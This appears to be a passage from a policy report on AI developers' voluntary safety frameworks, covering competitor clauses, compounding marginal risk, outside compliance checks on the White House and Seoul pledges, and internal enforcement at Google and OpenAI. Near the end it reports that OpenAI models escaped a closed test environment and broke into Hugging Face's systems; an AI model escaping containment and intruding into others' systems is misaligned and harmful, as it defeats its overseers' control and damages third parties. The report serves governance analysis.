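The typical company could therefore triple its score using wording that already exists. The median was lowest for identifying risks, partly because no company commits to a process for finding kinds of danger that are not already on its list. Even the best existing wording is weak on risk analysis, where it scores lowest. No company states what probability of a disaster it would accept or sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get round them. Without such a standard, outsiders can see that a company has safeguards but can't tell whether they meet its own rule.

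Companies can set precise thresholds, but they may learn too late that a model has crossed one. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical AI self-improvement is that a new generation of model takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that this pace lasts for several months. Outsiders would have less room to dispute this than to dispute what counts as "meaningful" help, but the company would have to wait months to confirm it. OpenAI therefore also uses an earlier but vaguer sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

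Stelling and colleagues also examined whether companies promise to stop if their safeguards prove inadequate. No company scored above 50% on this, and eight scored 25% or less. Even xAI, one of the four that scored 50%, wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" in some circumstances.

These scores measure documents, not conduct, so a careful company with a short framework scores badly. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, and SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this may be because such companies face less pressure to carry out what they write. That would make sense, since a strict rule about dangerous models hardly restricts a company that has none.

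### Competitor clauses

A competitor clause lets a developer lower its safeguards if a rival proceeds without equivalent ones. OpenAI added one in April 2025. It applies if another company develops or releases a model at the High level, the lower of OpenAI's two thresholds, or at the Critical level, without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI writes, "we could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require", on these conditions:

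- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival has done.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI itself judges what the rival has done and how much the risk would rise. The duty to keep safeguards "more protective" than the rival's should stop two companies with the same clause from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But a single careless company can still lead everyone else to lower their safeguards, because "more protective" may mean only slightly more protective.

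There is a reasonable case for such a clause. If a terrorist can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards may drive away a company's customers without making anyone safer. The clause might also deter carelessness. In the earlier example where outsiders had an even chance of noticing a breach, a company earned $6.1 billion by breaking the rule alone and $6.0 billion by keeping it. If its rival also dropped the rule whenever the rival noticed a breach, the company could expect only about $4.9 billion from breaking it.

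*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), from the British nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more sceptical. It finds that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks weigh their risks relative to rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's clause at the time committed the company to press the US government for regulation if it ever used the clause. Meta treated a model as critical only if a disaster would not occur without "this particular model", so a second, equally dangerous model might not count. Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with tools already available, which might include other companies' models.

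The two research groups disagree about when Google DeepMind first made its commitments depend on competitors. Stelling and colleagues found no competitor provision in its framework before September 2025. Williams and colleagues date the idea to February, when DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The earlier date seems right, because that sentence already tied DeepMind's conduct to that of its rivals.

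Before a company can properly use such a clause, it has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. This is hard to do. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was still unsure whether its own model had crossed a threshold. Companies know much less about rivals' models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret.

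Even a company with perfect information could increase the danger. Williams and colleagues point out that the risk of misuse stays the same only if criminals know about the less protected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. With accidents, such as a chatbot sometimes giving harmful medical advice, the harm is likely to grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the total whatever the first one does.

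### How small increases add up

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to what already exists. It is often easier to estimate than total risk, and Williams and colleagues think it is generally a sensible measure. It becomes a problem when the baseline moves. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted disaster is 1%, and that a company may release a model or relax a safeguard if this raises the risk by no more than a tenth of its current level. Five companies each make four such decisions. The table compares the result if every decision uses the full allowance with the result if every decision adds a constant 0.1 percentage points.

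| Decisions by all companies | Each adds a tenth of current risk | Each adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 3.0% |

After 20 decisions, the risk is almost seven times as high, although nobody has broken the rule. The risk compounds because each company starts from a level that includes everything its rivals have added. The constant steps don't compound, but they still triple the risk. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and contrast it with a sudden race to the bottom, in which one company's carelessness quickly leads many others to relax their safeguards.

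A fixed allowance would prevent the rise. If the five companies agreed to add no more than 0.1 points between them, each could add 0.02 points before having to stop. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons at least has a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, but its competitor clause adds a baseline that moves.

A company can help cause a large danger even when its marginal risk is zero. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% if nobody offers an unsafe model and 5% if at least one company does. Once two companies offer one, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would not lower the risk, although together they have added four percentage points. If the rival improves first, OpenAI's clause does not explicitly require OpenAI to restore its own safeguards.

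Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every company liable.

### What else OpenAI changed in 2025

The same revision reduced OpenAI's capability levels from four to two. OpenAI said it dropped "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in how it ran the framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the change as a way to tie each level to a specific duty. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. This is a fair defence, since a level without consequences commits the company to nothing. But the lower levels could also have shown outsiders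 that a model was approaching a dangerous level.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. The revised framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm from a model that helped swing an election would probably not meet these criteria. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

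The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The 2023 version had a Critical threshold for models that could create content persuading almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Mowshowitz argued that society could not cope with such a model even if it had prepared in advance, and that a company should track risks "long before they become problems". OpenAI's decision follows from its criteria, but the company introduced those criteria in the same revision. The substitutes are also weaker in one respect. They restrict what customers may do, but this framework no longer requires OpenAI to hold back a model because of its persuasive ability, however great. OpenAI's 2026 document for regulators covers harmful manipulation again, but describes the company's approach as "exploratory" and sets no levels for it.

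Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses developers' safety practices at AI Lab Watch, gave a more mixed verdict in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He thought the new version explained more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together, and he welcomed its attention to models that might act against the company's intentions while its own staff are using them. But he concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

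### Honest revision and moved goalposts

Some of OpenAI's changes to its rules show why a company might need to revise them. OpenAI used to judge safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, a method it now calls flawed. A rule that nobody could change would have preserved the mistake. OpenAI also reports that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training. A rule that required tests only after very large training runs could have left those improvements untested.

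Rigidity also creates the risk that a company will drop a rule altogether when it cannot meet it, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to pause. A looser rule might have survived. But a rule that a company can waive whenever it becomes expensive is of little use, like a ban on building in a flood plain that the government lifts for anyone who wants to build. A company's reason for changing a rule therefore matters. Evidence that a test doesn't work, or that a danger is smaller than the company thought, is a good reason to revise a threshold. The discovery that the threshold will delay a profitable product is not, because the company made the promise for that situation. News about a rival is harder to classify, since it can change both the danger and the cost of keeping the rule.

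Outsiders can't observe a developer's motives for revising its code, but they can check whether it published a list of changes with a reason for each. Stelling and colleagues argue that without such a list, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision reflects what the developer has learned or weakens its commitments. OpenAI published such a list in 2025, and Anthropic explained its 2026 revision at length. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for several changes that Google DeepMind made in September 2025. In one threshold, DeepMind had given AI research at twice the pace of 2020–2024 as an example, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

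A company can candidly explain why it is weakening a rule, so an explanation alone doesn't make the revision credible. A revision is more credible if the company announces it before knowing which models the new rule will let through, and if people who aren't responsible for the launch have to approve it. It also helps if the company replaces any protection it removes with one that outsiders can check at least as well. OpenAI gave reasons for its 2025 revision and added a requirement for a written report on safeguards, but the revision had no advance notice or independent approval and set no new threshold for persuasion.

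The changes at xAI look worse. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues report that its Grok 4 model exceeded those for cybersecurity. In August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, xAI published the final version without those thresholds. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" to a statement that it "may notify" them. A draft binds a company less than a final text, and xAI may have had good technical reasons for the changes, but it published no clear justification.

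## How outsiders check compliance and what they have found

Anyone could compare xAI's draft framework with the final version, because both were public. Finding out whether a company does what its framework requires is much harder, because most of the relevant work, such as testing a model or guarding it against theft, happens inside the company.

### What an outsider can see

Outsiders can most easily obtain the evidence that companies publish, including safety frameworks, blog posts and model cards. A model card is a short report on what a model can do and how the developer tested it. The company decides what goes into these documents.

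Questionnaires can reveal more. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, regularly grades AI companies. OpenAI disclosed in its answers for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, although California law already required it to report some. But companies can ignore questionnaires, and four of the nine did. Leaks and press investigations sometimes reveal what a company would rather hide, but outsiders can't rely on them.

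Outsiders can also test a model once it is on the market. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal. Such tests give direct evidence of how a model behaves, but not of whether its developer ran the pre-release tests it had promised or whether a thief could copy the model. Checking either requires access to the company's records and staff.

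When outsiders find no sign that a company kept a promise, the company may have broken it, or may have kept it without publishing anything. Suppose that 60 out of 100 companies keep a promise to protect their models from theft, but only half of those 60 describe their precautions in public. The 40 that break the promise have no precautions to describe. Outsiders find nothing from 70 companies, 30 of which kept the promise. Of the silent companies, 57% broke the promise, compared with 40% of all companies, so silence is far from proof of a breach. If companies also had a duty to publish, and 54 of the 60 did so, only 46 would be silent, and 87% of those would have broken the promise.

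### The pledges to the White House

The voluntary pledge that has been checked most thoroughly required its signatories to publish almost nothing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) grouped its eight commitments under safety, security and trust. Eight more companies signed in September and Apple followed in July 2024, but nobody set up a way to monitor what the signatories did.

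Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the wording of the pledge. For example, one commitment was to secure model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. This commitment became three indicators, and a company earned one point each for describing its security practices for weights, having a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and limiting access to people who need it.

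The researchers searched for evidence up to the end of 2024 and counted only what the companies themselves had made public, not leaks or press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company received a zero on an indicator if its documents were inadequate or if the search found none.

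The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average scores for the eight commitments vary even more than the company scores.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people recognise AI-generated content | 92% | 14 |
| Reporting capabilities, limitations and test results | 64% | 1 |
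| Research on risks to society | 55% | 1 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 2 |
| Testing for dangers, with outside experts | 35% | 2 |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0 |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 3 |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% | 0 or 1 |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The summary gives an average of 17% and lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points, while the detailed results give 23% and award Palantir all three points. Security has the lowest score either way. Silence is also weaker evidence of non-compliance here than on other subjects, since a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators using public information, so the others could probably have disclosed something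 without helping a thief.

The highest score in the table is inflated because only eight of the 16 companies made models that produce audio or images, and the others received their points automatically. The eight companies to which the commitment applied averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the study as showing that companies were most committed to measures such as watermarking, but does not mention that the commitment did not apply to half of them.

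A company that scored zero might not have been bound by the pledge. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company that signed in July and never built such a model arguably had no duties under it. The September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model under either version, which made the scores comparable but could count a company as failing when the pledge didn't apply.

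The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. The pledge said only that companies would protect children, so the researchers gave credit for any constructive step and ignored conduct that undermined that goal.

### Did the White House pledge change anything?

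The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work on the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

These are largely the same companies. All six Forum members signed in July, and the only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%, below the September average. Signing early therefore explains little by itself. The two extra months probably don't explain the gap either, because even the September group had more than 15 months to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. Forum members are mostly large developers of advanced models, so they have more to report and more staff to do it. The Forum has also published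 technical guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped. A small part of its members' lead comes from the scoring, because one of the 30 points went largely to companies that shared information on risks through the Forum.

These findings don't show that the pledge caused the conduct. The researchers would have needed to know what the companies were doing before July 2023, or to compare them with similar companies that never signed. Every signatory reported its models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. A promise that costs money and impresses few customers is a better test. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. But a company might have signed such an agreement even without the pledge.

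### The Future of Life Institute's grades

While the White House study checked whether companies had kept one pledge, the Future of Life Institute grades their safety practices more generally. Its latest assessment, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The institute collected public documents, press reports and test results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

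The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the previous edition, allows a comparison.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
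| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

OpenAI's drop from C+ to C matters little, because its score fell by only 0.03 and happened to cross the grade boundary at 2.3. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are large enough to deserve attention, though the institute also added indicators on safety incidents and military use between the editions, and one new expert joined the panel.

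The panel's most important finding for voluntary codes is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pause commitments. This finding is more solid than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new texts. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel pointed out that Anthropic had first promised to pause alone and later promised only to consider pausing, depending on competitors, whereas its finding on OpenAI relied on the 2025 competitor clause, which doesn't expressly cancel the pause.

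Counting clauses would have missed much of this, because a pause commitment can stay in the text while an exception elsewhere makes it easier to avoid. In December 2025, METR still listed all four companies among the eight whose frameworks contained conditions for halting development, although OpenAI had added its competitor clause eight months earlier. The finding shows that the companies openly weakened their codes, which is different from violating them.

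The grades are even weaker evidence of broken promises. Most indicators compare a company with what the experts consider adequate, so a company that promised little and kept its word could still fail. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful and often can't distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

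The institute is not neutral either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several of its reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share those concerns. Some of the index reflects this directly. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another records whether it answered the institute's own survey. A company might reasonably decline both and still keep its safety promises. But two indicators out of 37 can't account for the gap between Anthropic and xAI.

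Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It argues that businesses using such models can build in the safety controls they need, and that open models prevent a few companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection has some force, because one indicator rewards developers for preventing customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are public. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model more closely than they could through a company's website.

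But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral has no safety framework. A developer can publish its thresholds and test results whether or not it publishes the weights, and testing before release matters more if it can't withdraw the model afterward. Mistral had also promised to publish a framework.

### Who kept the Seoul promise

That promise is unusually easy to check. The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required signatories to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A company that had published nothing by then had missed the deadline, regardless of its internal work.

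Between six and ten of the original 16 signatories met the commitment. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, includes frameworks from ten of them, though xAI's was at first only a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that graded the companies nine days after the deadline, applied a stricter standard. It found that six had publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment and ten had not, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. No company scored higher than Anthropic's B−, because the watchdog found all the companies' risk thresholds vague and incomplete.

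Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed just before the deadline, and the British government added them to its list on 7 February (MLex, 2025). Nvidia and Magic have published frameworks, bringing the total to 12 of the 20 signatories. MiniMax and 01.AI were still missing from METR's list in December 2025.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that failed to honour the commitment they made in Seoul, including all three Chinese ones. IBM and Samsung are less clear-cut cases. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing AI governance without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six published nothing of the kind. Two of them, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The Chinese companies work under binding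 national rules on matters such as security assessments, which may make voluntary documents seem less useful to them, but those rules don't release them from the commitment.

The Seoul pledge is nevertheless better evidence than the White House pledge that a promise can change what companies do. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that companies had announced more than half of the 12 or so frameworks in 2025. The deadline was February of that year, so the pledge probably led some companies to write a framework earlier than they otherwise would have, or to write one at all. This does not show that they followed their frameworks. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, and outsiders have no comparable way to check whether they keep that promise.

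### Safety reports that came late

A framework is of little use to outsiders unless the company reports how it applied the framework to each model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until mid-April. Google called the first release experimental and considered the card due when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

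The public had been using the model for about three weeks without the report, and faced the same risks whatever Google called the release. But the White House pledge, which Google had also signed, set no deadline for reports on new models, so outsiders could prove the delay but not that Google had broken that pledge.

xAI had a weaker defence. Its draft framework of February 2025 promised a final version within three months, and the company took six. It also released Grok 4 in July without a report on its safety tests, and published a model card only in August. In the first case xAI missed a date it had set itself. In the second, users again had the model before they could read how the company had tested it.

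### What would make a promise checkable

Checking compliance first requires precise criteria, which Stelling and colleagues found that safety frameworks largely lack. A promise to publish test results "on or before the day anyone outside the company can use a new model, including experimental versions" would have settled the argument over Gemini. Wang and colleagues add that a commitment should fit the company making it, since a promise to protect model weights means little from a firm that develops hardly any models. They recommend that each commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show the company has fulfilled it.

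Companies would also need to be required to disclose that evidence, because otherwise outsiders cannot tell a careful but secretive company from a careless one. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, six months after making a pledge, what they did about each part of it. They praise an Anthropic web page that lists the company's voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken, but such a page still contains only the company's own account. For example, Salesforce said it encouraged outsiders to report flaws, but the researchers found that its reward programme did not specify that it covered AI systems.

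Some claims need an independent auditor, either because the evidence is secret or because the company benefits from a particular answer. For example, a company that must add costly safeguards once a model crosses a threshold has a reason not to declare that the model has crossed it. An auditor could examine the test results behind the company's decision, or confirm that a security programme exists without publishing its details.

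The Future of Life Institute's panel found that almost no company obtained an independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish. OpenAI reported that outsiders finished testing a model only after its staff had used it widely for some time, so the tests came too late to catch dangers from that internal use. An Illinois law, SB 315, now includes a requirement for independent audits.

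The amount of checking needed depends on what a company would gain by breaking its promise and what it would lose if caught. The company in the earlier example would gain $1 billion and lose $1.8 billion of trust, so it keeps its promise only if the chance of discovery is above 56%. An auditor who finds the breach but is not allowed to tell anyone outside the company does not raise that chance.

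## Who inside a company can enforce its code

An outside auditor can report that a company broke its own rules, but someone inside the company has to hold back the model or replace the manager responsible. Companies have given parts of this job to advisers, committees, boards and trusts, and employees have sometimes taken it on without being asked.

| Enforcer | What it can decide | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it |
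|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside council (2019) | Nothing, only advise | Google | Google |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Require safeguards or stop a release | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Presumably that board |
| The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Appoint and remove the company's directors | Its existing members | Nobody inside the company |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove some directors, eventually a majority | Its existing trustees | A large enough majority of shareholders |
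| Staff | Nothing formally, but they can object, leave or go public | Management | Management |

### Google's council of advisers

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders, including a philosopher, a privacy researcher and a former diplomat. They were to meet four times that year to discuss difficult cases under Google's AI principles. Kent Walker, the company's chief legal officer, said the council could not veto projects but that its reports "will help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019).

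Critics immediately objected to two members. One ran a drone company, an awkward choice because Google had written its principles after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. The other, Kay Coles James, led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics accused her of hostility to gay and transgender people. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* reports that nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition for her removal. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

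Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who had agreed to serve, thought losing the council was a real loss. In *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019), she writes that the members were going to spend a day looking for weaknesses in Google's draft policy on face recognition. Google had picked outspoken people who knew things its own staff did not, and she believed the public would be less safe without the council, including the groups its critics said they were defending. At least one other member later judged the council ill-conceived.

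Bryson may well be right about the value of the advice, since a blunt outsider can find a flaw that employees have missed. But she also stresses that Google never meant the council to control the company, so it could not have enforced the principles even if it had survived. The employees had no formal power either, yet they changed a company decision in about a week. Google went further than they had asked, dropping all eight members instead of the one they wanted removed.

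### OpenAI's Charter and the dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's overseers had much more power on paper. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit without shareholders. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promised, unusually, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

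OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project with the right values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. Keeping this promise would cost OpenAI nearly everything it hoped to earn from its most important product. The Charter also leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival meets these conditions. In practice, its board would have had to force the decision on managers, staff and investors who stood to lose by it.

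By then the founders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and pay them a limited return. According to a judge's summary of the evidence in *Musk v. Altman* (FindLaw), OpenAI then moved all its employees and substantially all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary, but everyone who built the models now worked for a business with investors.

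On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he was not "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, which the crisis put in doubt. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. Sutskever and most of the others who had voted against him left the board.

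Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors, but they lost because their control was of little use without the staff, who could take their knowledge to Microsoft within days. A board in this position can dismiss a chief executive only if enough employees are willing to work for the next one.

The crisis is a less clear test of the Charter than people often suppose. The board did not accuse Altman of breaking it, although Helen Toner, a departing director, later said that he had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors also explained themselves so poorly that even employees who did not care about money might have sided with Altman. A later inquiry did not settle the matter. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation, says that the inquiry produced no written report and that Altman's allies have since filled the board.

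### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received anything close to the promised share. Tech Brew relays a report that the team received 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

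The promise was vague enough to make a breach hard to prove. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023, and so owed the team 20 units by July 2027. It could keep the promise by providing 5 units a year, or by providing 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned which schedule applied. The amount promised also did not grow with the company. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units in four years, and the team's 20 units would be 1.3% of the total.

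Even on the most generous reading, OpenAI showed little sign of intending to keep its pledge. Managers set the team's allowance every quarter and, according to Kahn's sources, routinely refused its requests for more. No committee or director was responsible for making them honour the pledge. The sources thought only Sutskever had enough influence to argue for the team successfully, and he never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement. Most said the shortage then got worse, though one said it had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

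### Conditions from two attorneys general

OpenAI's managers could ignore a research team, but they could not ignore the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. OpenAI wanted to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so that it could raise money more easily. In October 2025 the attorneys general let the plan go ahead on conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, counts 20 of them. These are the most relevant to enforcement:

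- When directors of the new company decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and stop the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

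The committee has used its power to delay releases. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested a delay "two times" and that other releases had slipped because the committee wanted more information. He recalled no resistance from the company. This is better evidence of internal enforcement than anything in Google's case, but Kolter did not publicly say which models were involved or how long the delays lasted. If the delays were short and the releases minor, they would be weak evidence of what the committee could do in a crisis.

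Its independence is doubtful in other ways. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board, with about a month left to meet the condition. The other directors therefore had to both look after the company and supervise it. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any staff of its own. The nonprofit also owns shares in the company worth close to $200 billion, which pay for its charitable work. If a delay reduced the company's value by 5%, the nonprofit would lose about $10 billion.

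A serious incident in the summer of 2026 showed how much a committee depends on the people it oversees to tell it about tests it might need to stop. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation but has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

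When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general required the new company to adopt the Charter, including its promise to step aside and assist a safer rival. But the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 did not repeat that promise (Euronews, 2026). OpenAI had also dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). The promise apparently still stands, but OpenAI has not explained how it would keep it.

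### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's founding mission in court. He had given about $38 million by 2020, and he sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had broken a charitable trust by building a business for private profit. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a specific charitable purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose.

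Some of the evidence was embarrassing for OpenAI. In September 2017 Brockman assured Musk that he would like to keep the nonprofit structure. In November he wrote in his private notes that he could not claim to be committed to it, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". A b-corp is a for-profit company with a social purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit arm, that his money came without conditions, and that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

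In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case before trial. She held that in California a donor, as well as the state attorney general, can sue to enforce the purpose of a charitable gift. She left it to the trial to decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts.

The trial did not answer that question. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk's lawyer announced an appeal (Michigan Public, *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), but the judge suggested it would be hard to win (Fortune, 2026).

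The verdict shows how hard it is to sue over a mission that changes gradually. Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and in 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI had become "the opposite of open". A donor who sued then would have had to show that a subsidiary with capped profits already betrayed the mission. By 2024 there was more to complain about, but the deadline had passed. Because Musk lost for suing too late, the verdict does not show that OpenAI kept its mission or that a founding mission has no legal force.

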